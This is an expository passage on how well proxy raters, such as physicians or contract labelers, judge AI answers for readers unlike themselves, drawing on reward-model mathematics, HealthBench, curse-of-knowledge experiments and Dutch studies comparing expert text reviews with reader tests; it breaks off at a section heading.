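# How accurately raters judge AI output for readers unlike themselves

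## What it means to rate for another reader

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge the systems' answers, and use these judgments to measure and train the systems. Often the person judging an answer is not the person it is for. For example, a physician scores an explanation that a patient will read, or a biology graduate scores a summary for people who never studied biology. A *proxy rater* is a person who judges a text on behalf of readers who differ from them in knowledge, literacy or situation. The people the text is for are its *target readers*. Relying on proxy raters assumes that they know, at least roughly, what target readers will make of a text. Researchers can check that assumption by testing some target readers.

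Suppose a physician is asked to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a patient would understand a chatbot's answer. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has asked what her latest blood test means. The chatbot replies that her blood is clotting a little too slowly, and that she should hold tonight's dose and call her clinic in the morning. The physician gives the answer a 4 because the sentences are short and the advice is sound. But clinicians use "hold" to mean "skip", and a patient could easily think it means she should take the dose as usual.

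### Four quantities behind one score

That 4 could be a claim about several different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

What the patient understands is a fact about her that we can test, for example by asking her whether she should take a tablet tonight. The correct answer is no, so if she says yes, she has not understood the text, however clear it looked to everyone involved. A *comprehension test* is a set of such questions or tasks, scored against a key.

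The patient's rating of the text measures her *perceived understanding*, meaning how well she says she understood it, which can be well above her test score. She may well give the text a 5 because nothing in it struck her as difficult.

The physician's *prediction* is a guess about the patient, and its accuracy depends on what exactly is being predicted. Patients will call this text clear but won't know what to do tonight, so a physician who predicts that they will do both is right about the first and wrong about the second.

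The physician may also have a personal *preference* for the answer because it is brief and uses the clinic's usual word. The physician wasn't asked for that preference, but a rater's own reaction is the easiest thing for the rater to consult, so it can influence the prediction. The physician's knowledge can also bias the prediction, because people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know or can grasp it. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*.

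Some recent medical studies keep these quantities apart by putting different questions to different people. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay participants rate the same chatbot answers to 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and the lay participants scored how easy the answers were to understand. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) divided the work similarly. Patients rated how far they agreed that a response was easy to understand, while medical professionals judged accuracy and style. On these scales, no physician had to guess what a patient would understand. The lay scores still measure perceived understanding, though, and a patient who misread "hold" would still have agreed that the answer was easy to understand.

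The lay participants who read the Reddit posts had not written them either, so they gave *third-party ratings*, which come from people who took no part in the exchange and are not its intended readers. A rating by the person who posted the question would have been a *first-party rating*. Lay raters presumably judge more like a worried patient than physicians do, but their ratings may still differ from the patient's own.

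### Proxy raters at work

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the contractors who score search results, tells raters to represent the people in their locale and to keep their own opinions and preferences out of the score. It also reminds them that users have experiences and needs that "may differ from your own". Raters therefore have to predict how those users would judge a result. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) contains the same passage. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) lists the September 2025 edition as the current one and cites Google's 2023 count of about 16,000 raters.

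Raters qualify to speak for users mostly by knowing their language and locale. Raters who do not know the locale well enough must tell their employer, and Google expects them to take a test on the manual before they start. Neither requirement covers schooling or health, so a 30-year-old graduate may end up speaking for an 80-year-old neighbor who left school at 14.

No single rating changes a page's position in the results. In a common format, Google says, a rater judges how well two sets of results fit the query, one from the current system and one from a version under test. Rijo counts 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023 and adds that court records show Google trains its systems on some of the ratings. Google also ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic that year, so it can see how actual searchers behave, although a click does not show what the searcher understood.

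The raters behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had looser instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to rank the model's answers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the labelers could not see where an answer would end up. In one sample prompt, the user asks for a summary for a second-grade student, so an adult contractor has to judge what a seven-year-old can follow. The researchers told labelers to follow the user's intention. But for borderline cases in the final evaluations, they told labelers to consider which answer they themselves would rather get from an assistant, a preference Google tells its raters to leave out.

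Ouyang and colleagues called their labelers "clearly not representative" of everyone the model affects. They said the training had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers.

Researchers also use proxy raters to evaluate systems built only for non-experts. In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assembled two collections of biomedical papers with summaries for the public, one from PLOS journals and one from eLife, and trained a model to write such summaries. Two judges, both with at least a bachelor's degree in biomedical science, then rated the model's summaries of ten papers from each collection. One criterion was "layness", which meant how well a non-expert could understand the text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Layness averaged 3.0 for both collections.

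The 3.0 is hard to interpret because the judges saw the paper's technical abstract and the published lay summary beside each summary, so they could fill gaps that would have stopped a reader who had neither. The two averages were identical, but the judges gave different reasons for them in their comments. They said that the PLOS summaries kept jargon and that the eLife summaries sometimes simplified so far that they could mislead. A standard formula that estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences put the model's PLOS summaries at grade 14.6 and its eLife summaries at 10.9. No lay readers took part in this evaluation, so the 3.0 is an untested prediction, and we don't know whether lay readers' judgments would have been closer to the judges' ratings or to the formula's results.

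In HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, physicians make their predictions in advance. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a set of 5,000 conversations between AI models and users, who include laypeople and health professionals. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, with negative scores counted as zero. One theme of the benchmark is whether the answer suits the user's expertise, and the communication criteria cover whether the intended user would find it easy to understand.

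A physician decides what a layperson will need from an answer, and a grader, which can be an AI model, later decides whether the answer provides it. As evidence that a model can do this, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite the benchmark's finding that the model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Agreement with physicians is a sensible check for a criterion about drug doses, because physicians are the right authority on doses. But when the criterion is whether a layperson can follow the text, both the model and the physicians are judging on the layperson's behalf, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

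Newer benchmarks still rely on physicians' judgment for lay-facing answers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, of which 1,004 address patients, relatives or other lay users. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer earns credit only if it meets at least 10. Zheng and colleagues chose that threshold because physicians' own answers, scored by other physicians, met about a third of the criteria on average. The threshold therefore reflects what physicians typically cover, and it applies to lay-facing cases as well as professional ones.

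### How a comparison becomes a reward

A rating can do more than grade a finished system. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a model that learns from human ratings to score outputs and whose scores then guide the training of another model. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and a simple equation ties the numbers to people's choices:

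P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For each pair, the training penalty is −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). The penalty is small if the winner scores far above the loser and large if it scores far below, so training pushes the scores toward the choices people made. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high r.

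The equation uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It also has no term for who chose, so if experts choose, r measures what experts choose.

This determines which of a proxy rater's errors affect the comparison. Let u stand for how well a text serves its target readers, on the same scale as r, and let b be the amount by which an expert overestimates it. Experts then choose A with probability σ((u_A − u_B) + (b_A − b_B)). If they overestimate every text equally, b_A − b_B is zero and they choose A as often as the target readers would. But if the overestimate grows with how technical the text is, because experts easily read terms that confuse other people, b_A − b_B always shifts their choices toward the more technical text.

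Suppose text A is technical, text B is plain, and B serves readers better, with u_A − u_B = −0.5. Readers would choose A 38% of the time. If experts overestimate A by 0.8 more than they overestimate B, the difference they perceive is −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and they choose A 57% of the time. A reward model that fits the experts' choices will score A above B by 0.3, and a chatbot trained on that reward will drift toward text that serves its readers worse. Hiring more experts would make the 57% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

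These numbers are illustrative, and others give a milder result. If readers strongly favor the plain text, with a difference of −2, they choose A 12% of the time and the same experts choose it 23% of the time. More of the individual labels are wrong, but most still favor B. The majority flips only when the readers' preference for the plain text is weaker than the experts' bias toward the technical one.

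How often that happens depends on how close the pairs are. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally close and all labelers interchangeable, each labeler would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time. That corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6, twice the bias in the example. Score differences vary a lot between real pairs, so a bias of 0.8 would probably leave many majorities unchanged and distort the close ones.

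An equal overestimate is harmless only in comparisons, though. It matters a great deal when a rating is used on its own, such as a layness score of 3.0 or a judgment of whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion. A physician who is equally overoptimistic about patients when rating two chatbots can rank them correctly and still approve both when neither is fit for patients.

### Errors of level, ordering and agreement

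Suppose that 50% of patients understand one leaflet, 60% understand another and 70% understand a third. A physician who guesses 70%, 80% and 90% makes an error of *level*, because each guess is 20 points too high but the leaflets are in the right order. A physician who guesses 70%, 60% and 50% makes an error of *ordering*, because the average is right but the order is backwards. Most raters presumably make both kinds of error. If a study reports only the average error, it does not show whether the rater can tell which text is clearer. Reporting only a correlation leaves open whether the clearer text is clear enough.

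Errors of *agreement* are differences between raters. If two physicians read the same leaflet and predict different numbers for the same outcome in the same patients, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement can be severe. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ten psychiatrists rated AI answers to patients' questions, and their coefficient of agreement was 0.110, where 1 would be perfect. The two judges in the study by Goldsack and colleagues agreed more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for the PLOS summaries and 0.54 for the eLife ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

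Disagreement between raters is the easiest of these errors to measure, because it requires no target readers. The usual remedy is to average several raters, which works well against individual quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share. The experts in the worked example could agree perfectly and still be wrong about the readers. Ouyang and colleagues ran a partial test by hiring a second set of labelers who had produced none of the training data. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the original group. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's customers prefer, since both sets of labelers came from the same vendors.

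The same limit applies to the most detailed study of disagreement on HealthBench, in which Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. Consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, which the data cannot separate because no physician graded the same case twice. The small share due to leniency suggests that the physicians were about equally strict, but it doesn't show that their shared standard fits patients. If all 186 overrated the clarity of every answer by the same amount, the 2.4% would not rise.

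In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty about the medicine itself made almost no difference, at 13.4%. Leaving the reader unspecified might also raise disagreement, because each physician may picture a different patient, but HealthBench's labels do not separate this gap from other missing context.

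## Experiments on predicting what beginners know

Two physicians who disagree about whether patients will understand an answer can only find out who is right by testing the patients. Psychologists have run simpler versions of that test for decades. They give one group a piece of knowledge, ask them to predict how people without it will do on a task, and then test people without it. The tasks are artificial and involve things like tapped songs, voicemail menus and trivia questions, but the experimenter can often control who knows what, which nobody can do with working physicians.

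### Tapped songs and voicemail

The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. Newton gave participants called tappers a list of 25 famous songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each tapper picked a song and knocked its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers had predicted that listeners would identify about half of the songs, according to a web note called *Tappers and Listeners*. Listeners named three of the 120 songs, or 2.5%, according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. Tappers presumably heard the melody in their heads as they knocked, while listeners heard only the knocks.

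Bad luck explains little of the overestimate of more than 47 percentage points, because with three successes in 120 tries, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 7%. This is an error of level. Three successes are far too few to show whether tappers could order the songs by how easy they were to recognize.

Someone who had no idea might also guess 50%, because it is the middle of the scale. If the listeners had named 90% of the songs, the same guess would have been a large underestimate. So we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the error came from knowing the tune. To find out, we would need predictions from people who did not know which song was coming.

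In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and novices to estimate how long beginners would need for a task on a mobile phone, which many people had never used at the time. According to OpenSesame, a seller of online training courses, the beginners had to learn things such as how to save and erase a voicemail message, and the more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the beginners' time. This result is more informative than Newton's single gap, because a general habit of guessing low would not explain why experts guessed lowest.

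Hinds also tried techniques for correcting the underestimate, but the experts were resistant to them. She suggested that people with intermediate expertise may predict beginners' times more accurately. Her result again concerns the overall level of the estimates. An expert whose estimates are all half the true time could still know that call forwarding takes longer to learn than voicemail.

### Four experiments with trivia questions

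Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured both kinds of error. They used 40 general-knowledge questions that 100 students had already answered without help, with true success rates that ranged from 2% to 89% and averaged 44%. Other students from the same pool then estimated the percentage of people who would know each answer without studying it. The error of level is the average estimate minus the average true rate. The correlation between a student's 40 estimates and the 40 true rates measures how well the student ordered the questions by difficulty, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

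In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer and then made their estimate. They went through the set three times. Their own scores rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third, and their overestimate of other people grew from 9 points to 12. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

A correlation is hard to picture, but we can convert it into the chance of putting two randomly chosen questions in the right order. If estimates and true rates both follow a bell curve, that chance is

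P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to ordering 68.5% of pairs correctly, and a correlation of 0.49 corresponds to 66.3%. So the students did only modestly better than chance, and doubling their own knowledge led to a small but real drop, of about two pairs in every hundred.

The second experiment is more useful for thinking about proxy raters because it separates the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of seeing the question again. Another 132 students followed the same routine but never saw the answers to a random half of the questions. Their own scores on those questions stayed at about 37%. In the third experiment, 131 students made estimates without having to answer first, and half of the questions had the correct answer next to them. The table gives values from the straight lines that Tullis and Feder fitted across the rounds.

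| Experiment and round | Overestimate, answer withheld | Overestimate, answer shown | Correlation, answer withheld | Correlation, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, round 1 | 0 points | 6 points | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Second experiment, round 3 | 1 point | 10 points | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Third experiment, round 1 | 3 points | 10 points | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Third experiment, round 3 | 4 points | 12 points | 0.41 | 0.51 |

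On the questions whose answers they never saw, students were almost exactly right about the average, at least in the second experiment. Seeing the answers made them too optimistic, but also better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Tullis and Feder attribute the improvement to what an answer reveals about difficulty. If the answer is a name you have barely heard of, the question is probably hard for everyone. By the formula above, the share of question pairs put in the right order rose only from about 65% to about 68%. Still, this counts against the idea that knowledge makes people worse judges of beginners in every respect. An expert could plausibly be a reasonable judge of which of two texts is clearer, even if they misjudge whether a text is clear enough.

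The ordering did get worse over the rounds of the second experiment, but it declined as much on the questions where students had learned nothing as on those where the same students had learned nearly every answer. Repetition or boredom therefore looks like a better explanation than knowledge. Tullis and Feder acknowledge that repeated questioning hurt the ordering either way, yet they conclude more generally that learning impairs prediction. Their second experiment supports that conclusion for level but not really for ordering.

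In the third experiment, neither error changed reliably from round to round, even though students learned most of the answers they saw (on a final test, they scored 76% on those and 33% on the others). Dropping the requirement to answer first seems to have stopped the overestimate from growing, but when the answer was on the screen, the overestimate was already there in the first round.

The fourth experiment tested that requirement directly, with 352 students. Each student studied ten of the answers once, ten twice, ten three times and ten not at all. One group then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, while the other group made all their estimates before answering any questions. In both groups, the overestimate rose steeply with the number of times students had studied an answer. The difference between unstudied questions and those studied three times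 had a Cohen's d of about 1, a large effect by convention. This difference was somewhat smaller in the group that estimated first. The two groups ordered the questions equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

This last design comes closest to the problem with paired comparisons, where an expert's overestimate of what beginners know does harm if it is larger for one text than for the other. Each student's overestimate was larger for the questions that student had studied. When raters know more about some items than others, their overestimates can therefore lead them to rank the items in the wrong order.

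### Too little adjustment or too few cues

On one explanation, people start from what they themselves know and then adjust for the other person, but stop too soon. Raymond Nickerson gave an influential account of this kind in 1999. In its simplest form, a prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = w × (own knowledge) + (1 − w) × (others' knowledge)

When w is 0, the prediction is correct, and when w is 1, people assume that everyone knows what they know. Newton's tappers knew the song for certain, so their prediction of 50% corresponds to a w of about 0.49. In the third round of Tullis and Feder's first experiment, the students scored 88% and the novices scored 44%, so the students' 12-point overestimate corresponds to a w of 0.28. These weights describe the errors but don't explain them. The proposed explanation is that adjusting takes effort, so w stays above zero even when people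 know it should not. If that is right, weakening people's reliance on their own knowledge should improve their predictions.

Tullis and Feder defend a different explanation for errors of ordering. We can't directly observe what other people know, so we infer it from cues. Before you learn an answer, your own struggle with the question is a good cue, because a question that stumps you will probably stump others like you. Once you have learned all the answers, you get every question right within a few seconds, so your own experience no longer helps you tell hard questions from easy ones. You may realize this and discount your experience, but you have no better cue to replace it, so your predictions become noisier.

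The two explanations differ over how much weight people give to their own experience as they learn. Tullis and Feder measured this with two regressions for each student, using the student's own success on each question and the time it took:

true rate = a + v₁ × (own success) + v₂ × (own time) + error

estimate = c + u₁ × (own success) + u₂ × (own time) + error

The v weights measure how informative the student's experience is, and the u weights measure how much the student relies on it. If people adjust too little, u should exceed v, and the gap should widen with learning. In the first experiment the gap narrowed between the first round and the third, with u falling from about 0.57 to 0.30 on the fitted lines and v from about 0.48 to 0.29. By the third round, students were giving their own experience roughly the weight it deserved, but they were ordering the questions worse than at the start.

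The fourth experiment deliberately reduced students' reliance on their own experience. Those who estimated before answering relied on it less than the others did (0.48 against 0.55), but they ordered the questions no more accurately. Tullis and Feder take this as evidence that the problem is a lack of good cues.

It is decent evidence, but the same experiment also provides some evidence for the other side. Experience should have had a weight of only about 0.35 in both groups, so even the students who relied on it less still relied on it too much, as we would expect if people adjust too little. The change in reliance was also small, and a larger one might have improved the ordering.

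Tullis and Feder say they can't tell from their data which of two explanations accounts for errors of level. Students may have started from their own ability to answer, or they may have judged a question easy because an answer came to mind easily. Some psychologists think this second mistake causes the curse of knowledge as a whole. Tullis and Feder doubt that it explains the ordering, because students relied less on their own speed and success as these became less informative.

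The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If raters adjust too little, a developer could ask them to adjust more, or measure the average overestimate on a few texts and subtract it. If raters lack cues, neither step will help them tell which text is clearer, so they need information about the readers.

### Telling people to imagine someone else

The usual remedy is to tell raters whom to judge for. Google tells its search raters to represent the people in their locale, and a developer could likewise tell a physician to picture a patient. Earlier experiments that Tullis and Feder cite suggest that such instructions may not help. Pohl and Hell (1996) warned participants about the bias, and Damen and colleagues (2020) told theirs to focus on the other person's perspective, but neither step reduced it. In Kennedy's (1995) study of accounting decisions, rewards and penalties meant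 to make people ignore their own knowledge didn't help either.

In 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018, *Perspective Mistaking*) tested whether people judge someone more accurately when they take that person's perspective. They first described some of the planned tests to 336 online workers, of whom 68% expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy and 16% expected no difference.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a photograph of a face or a posture, picked out fake smiles, or decided whether someone on video was lying. The control group received no special instructions. The second group read instructions to imagine being the person and to remember that the person might see things differently. The second group evidently tried, since they reported considering the other perspective more than the control group did.

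Perspective takers were slightly less accurate than control participants, with a pooled Cohen's d of −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.12). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen perspective taker would outscore a randomly chosen control participant about 43% of the time. The evidence that perspective taking reduces accuracy is not very strong, because few of the individual experiments showed it clearly and one of the fake-smile experiments found the opposite. But a sizable benefit would have shown up. Telling people to think especially hard, to empathize or to mimic the facial expression did not raise accuracy either.

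In nine more experiments, people who knew something about each other, such as spouses, friends, and strangers who had just had a conversation, predicted each other's attitudes and preferences. Eyal and colleagues again found no consistent gain in accuracy from imagining the other person's perspective. In the final experiment, they compared this with talking to the other person about the matter, and only talking made predictions more accurate.

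Telling people to take another person's perspective does change how they think. Eyal and colleagues also used a puzzle in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister then moves it to a red one. Participants say how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. The more likely they think she is to look first in the red one, the more their own knowledge has biased their answer. Perspective taking reduced this kind of bias, but what people used in place of their own view was no more accurate on the other tests. Tullis and Feder's students had much the same problem when they stopped relying on their own experience.

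Instructing a proxy rater to imagine the reader can still help. Eyal and colleagues point out that if two people are known to differ in a particular direction, any shift away from one's own view in that direction automatically improves accuracy. Physicians know more medicine than most patients, so a physician who imagines a patient and lowers every clarity rating by a point may well end up closer to the truth on average. The physician would still rank the answers in the same order, having learned nothing about which ones confuse patients. Reviewers of texts have also tried checklists, which direct attention to particular features instead of to an imagined person.

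Most of these tests counted how often people correctly identified an emotion, a smile or a lie, so they don't separate level from ordering. They also concern feelings and honesty, not knowledge. Perspective taking failed on these tests, which is a reason to distrust it for clarity ratings but doesn't show that it fails there too.

### When predictions are better

The students in Tullis and Feder's experiments had a large advantage because they were making predictions about people like themselves. In the first round of the first experiment, they answered 43% of the questions correctly, and the students they were predicting had answered 44%, so their own experience was roughly representative. A biology graduate who rates a summary for people who left school at 16 can't rely on their own experience in the same way, even when the summary covers a topic the graduate has never studied.

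Information about the particular person helps too. Tullis and Feder cite two earlier studies, by Vesonder and Voss (1985) and by Jameson and colleagues (1993), in which predictions improved significantly once people received good cues about someone's experiences. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* similarly concludes that, for understanding other minds in general, perspective taking and closer attention to behavior are likely to help only in very specific circumstances, while asking the person directly works more widely.

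A milder option is to share the other person's situation. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures themselves. Across five experiments, people tended to underestimate the value of looking at the pictures. A proxy rater would do the equivalent by reading the text, which raters do anyway. This works less well for judging clarity than for predicting emotion, because a photograph of a snarling dog probably frightens most people, while the word "hold" gives a physician no trouble even when it confuses other readers.

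People who learned something recently might be better at predicting what beginners know, since they have the knowledge but may still remember the difficulty. Hinds's suggestion about intermediate users fits this idea. But Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, found in six experiments that people who had just tried a new product underestimated how quickly they would learn to use it. These people were predicting their own learning, but a rater new to a subject could be too pessimistic about other readers in the same way.

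Tullis and Feder suspect that the bias would grow if people forgot where their knowledge came from. Their students could easily trace what they knew to a study session a few minutes earlier, and so could discount it. Experts who learned their subject long ago may find this harder, since a cardiologist, for example, may not remember ever having had to learn what "hold" means on a prescription.

Students in these four experiments never found out how many novices had actually known an answer, so the results don't show whether raters would improve if they regularly saw how readers had done. The "feedback" students received was the correct answer to the trivia question, which made their overestimate worse.

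### From trivia questions to prose

A trivia question tests what someone already knows, but a text can explain what its reader doesn't know. A patient who has never heard of warfarin may still follow a leaflet that explains the drug, so a physician can be wrong about what patients know and right about what they will understand. The reverse can also happen if patients know every word but the sentences are too long to follow. Hinds's phone task is closer to reading because success depended on learning something new, but it measured time on task rather than understanding of a text.

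Laboratory experiments also overstate how much averaging can help. In the fourth trivia experiment, each student studied randomly chosen questions, so different students gave inflated estimates for different questions. Averaging many students' estimates would cancel much of that inflation. Averaging would help less with physicians, who have all learned roughly the same vocabulary and will tend to give inflated estimates for the same words.

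Misreading is even harder to predict than ignorance. A physician who tells a patient to "hold" tonight's tablet has to think of a second meaning for the word to foresee that the patient will take it. Predicting whether someone can answer a trivia question doesn't require this. Tullis and Feder cite experiments that come closer to testing it, by Keysar and Bly (1995) on idioms and by Keysar (1994) on sarcastic messages, in which people's own knowledge biased their predictions of how others would interpret the words.

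## Expert text reviews compared with reader tests

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how well experts foresee misreadings by asking them to mark every place in a text where its readers will have trouble. The researchers then record the problems that target readers have with the same text and compare the two lists. A *hit* is a predicted problem that readers do have, and a *false alarm* is one that they do not. Much of this work comes from the Netherlands, where researchers wanted to know whether expert reviews could replace reader tests, which are slow and expensive.

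### Getting readers to show their problems

Researchers have several ways to find out where readers struggle. In the plus-minus method, readers put a plus or a minus next to passages they like or dislike, for any reason, and then explain the marks in an interview. In a reader protocol, they read the text aloud and say what they are thinking as they go. Focus, a computer program, lets them click on a passage, type a comment and assign it to a category such as "I don't understand this". Researchers can also give readers a comprehension test.

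Readers can comment only on problems they notice. Pander Maat and Lentz (2003), in *Waarom het lezersprotocol zo'n goede methode is om begripsproblemen op te sporen*, measured how many they miss. They collected comments on two medicine leaflets, from 15 readers per method, and then gave the readers an unannounced multiple-choice test of about 20 questions. One question was whether you can drive while taking Teveten, a drug for high blood pressure. The leaflet said that treatment can cause dizziness or tiredness and that patients should be careful when driving, so the correct answer was yes, but with care. For every wrong answer or "I don't know", the researchers checked whether the same reader had reported trouble understanding the relevant passage.

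| Leaflet and method | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the reader had flagged | Relevant comments that matched a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teveten, reader protocol | 78 | 17 (22%) | 17 of 29 |
| Teveten, plus-minus | 93 | 8 (9%) | 8 of 20 |
| Cinnarizine, reader protocol | 117 | 21 (18%) | 21 of 41 |
| Cinnarizine, Focus | 116 | 15 (13%) | 15 of 29 |

Readers flagged at most 22% of what they misunderstood, compared with 32% in an earlier study by Pander Maat. They presumably never noticed many of the other mistakes, like a patient who reads "hold tonight's dose", which means to skip it, and takes her tablet. They may also have noticed some problems and then forgotten them. *Reading aloud and the delay of feedback* reports experiments in which readers detected fewer problems if they had to wait before commenting, which may explain why the plus-minus method did worst. About half of the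 comments concerned passages that the reader had understood.

Readers' comments are a flawed standard for judging experts. A reviewer may correctly predict that patients will misread "hold", but if they all misread it without any doubt, none of them will put a minus next to it. A study that relies on their comments will then count the prediction as a false alarm.

### What single reviewers find

De Jong and Lentz (1996), in *Expert judgements versus reader feedback*, asked 15 technical writers to identify the problems readers would have with a public information brochure. De Jong and Lentz also tested the brochure with 30 target readers, using plus-minus marks, a questionnaire and protocols of people using the text. The writers predicted only a small part of what the readers reported and listed many problems that the readers had not raised.

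Knowing the subject or the audience did not seem to help much. In *The evaluation of text quality*, Lentz and De Jong (1997) repeated the comparison with a government brochure about alcohol, using experts on the subject and the audience as well as technical writers. On average, these reviewers predicted less than 15% of the reader problems. They also disagreed with each other. In both studies, more than 70% of the predicted problems were each predicted by only one expert.

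One remedy is to tell reviewers what to look for. Elling and Lentz (2003), in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model*, tested the CCC model, a checklist by the Dutch linguist Jan Renkema. It applies three criteria to each of five levels of a text, from genre to presentation, which gives 15 points to check. The criteria are correspondence between the writer's aims and the reader's needs, consistency, and correctness. *Een evaluatiemodel*, which presents the model, gives unexplained technical terms as an example of poor correspondence.

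The reviewers Elling and Lentz call experts were advanced communication students or graduates from Utrecht University. They had a little over an hour of instruction in the checklist and practiced on another text. Each then reviewed a text alone and was told to name as many real reader problems, and as few others, as possible.

Ten experts reviewed "Your First Job", a Dutch tax office brochure for people aged 18 to 26, and listed 124 different problems. Other researchers had already tested the brochure on its target readers. Thirty readers using the plus-minus method had reported 130 problems, and the ten reviewers together predicted 16 of them (12%). Twenty-one readers using Focus had reported 206 problems, and the reviewers predicted 39 of them (19%). The average reviewer predicted 2.7 of the plus-minus problems and 5.7 of the Focus problems. Of the 124 problems the reviewers listed, 103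 (83%) were named by only one reviewer, and none was named by more than five.

These numbers are low, but the two groups of readers hardly agreed with each other either. Elling and Lentz singled out 20 problems that came up in both reader tests. If those were the only shared problems, as the paper's wording suggests, the Focus readers mentioned 15% of the problems on the plus-minus list, and the plus-minus readers mentioned 10% of those on the Focus list. By that measure, ten students with a checklist predicted readers' comments about as well as, or better than, another group of target readers did.

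The comparison isn't quite fair to the readers, who were not trying to predict anyone else's comments. The two methods also invite different comments. Spelling and punctuation made up 12% of the problems in Focus, which offers categories for them, and none of those in the plus-minus test. The 206 problems from 21 people must also include many that bothered only one person, and no reviewer could be expected to foresee those. The reviewers' 12% and 19% probably reflect these isolated problems as much as any failure to recognize what troubles readers.

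The ten reviewers did better on the 20 problems that both groups of readers reported, finding eight of them. But only about two of the ten reviewers named each of those eight, so a single reviewer found about 8% of the 20. In the alcohol study, two groups of ten experts working without a checklist had found 60% to 70% of a similar set of serious problems.

Reviewers also reported a wider range of problems than readers did, covering almost the whole checklist. Missing information and unsuitable wording made up 75% of the problems on the plus-minus list and 68% of those on the Focus list, but only 48% of those the reviewers reported. Elling and Lentz suggest this was because the reviewers had just practiced all 15 points on the checklist, and because they were judging the text for other people, whereas the plus-minus readers were commenting as its users.

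### The checklist on a medicine leaflet

Elling and Lentz used a stricter standard for their second text, the leaflet for Cinnarizine, a drug for dizziness and travel sickness. Pander Maat and Lentz also used this leaflet, and 30 target readers had already commented on it and taken the comprehension test. A problem counted as confirmed if the test showed it or if at least six readers had raised it. Seventeen problems qualified through the test and another 11 because enough readers had raised them, for a total of 28.

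Eighteen students reviewed the leaflet with the checklist and 14 without it. Both groups competed for a prize for the best predictor, gaining points for each hit and losing points for everything else.

| | With checklist (18 reviewers) | Without checklist (14 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed problems found by the average reviewer | 2.1 of 28 | 2.2 of 28 |
| Average share of a reviewer's detections that were hits | 17.7% | 21.3% |
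| Confirmed problems found by the whole group | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Different problems on the group's list | 130 | 102 |
| Share of those problems named by one reviewer only | 65% | 65% |

The checklist made no detectable difference. The groups were small and their members varied a lot, so the checklist could still have added about one hit per reviewer. But even then, the average reviewer would find only about three of the 28 problems.

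In *Methoden voor tekstevaluatie onder de loep*, their introduction to the journal issue in which the study appeared, De Jong and Schellens raise the possibility that an hour of instruction was too little, but note that the results agree with earlier ones. Elling and Lentz concede that much longer training might help, but suspect that any benefit would come from greater expertise in text quality, because the checklist itself is simple enough to learn quickly.

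Professional reviewers might well have done better than the students, but none took the leaflet test, so we can't say how far the students' score of 2.1 out of 28 applies to them. The technical writers in the 1990s studies also scored poorly, but their scores were based on readers' comments, a noisier standard than the 28 confirmed problems.

### What a panel gains and what it costs

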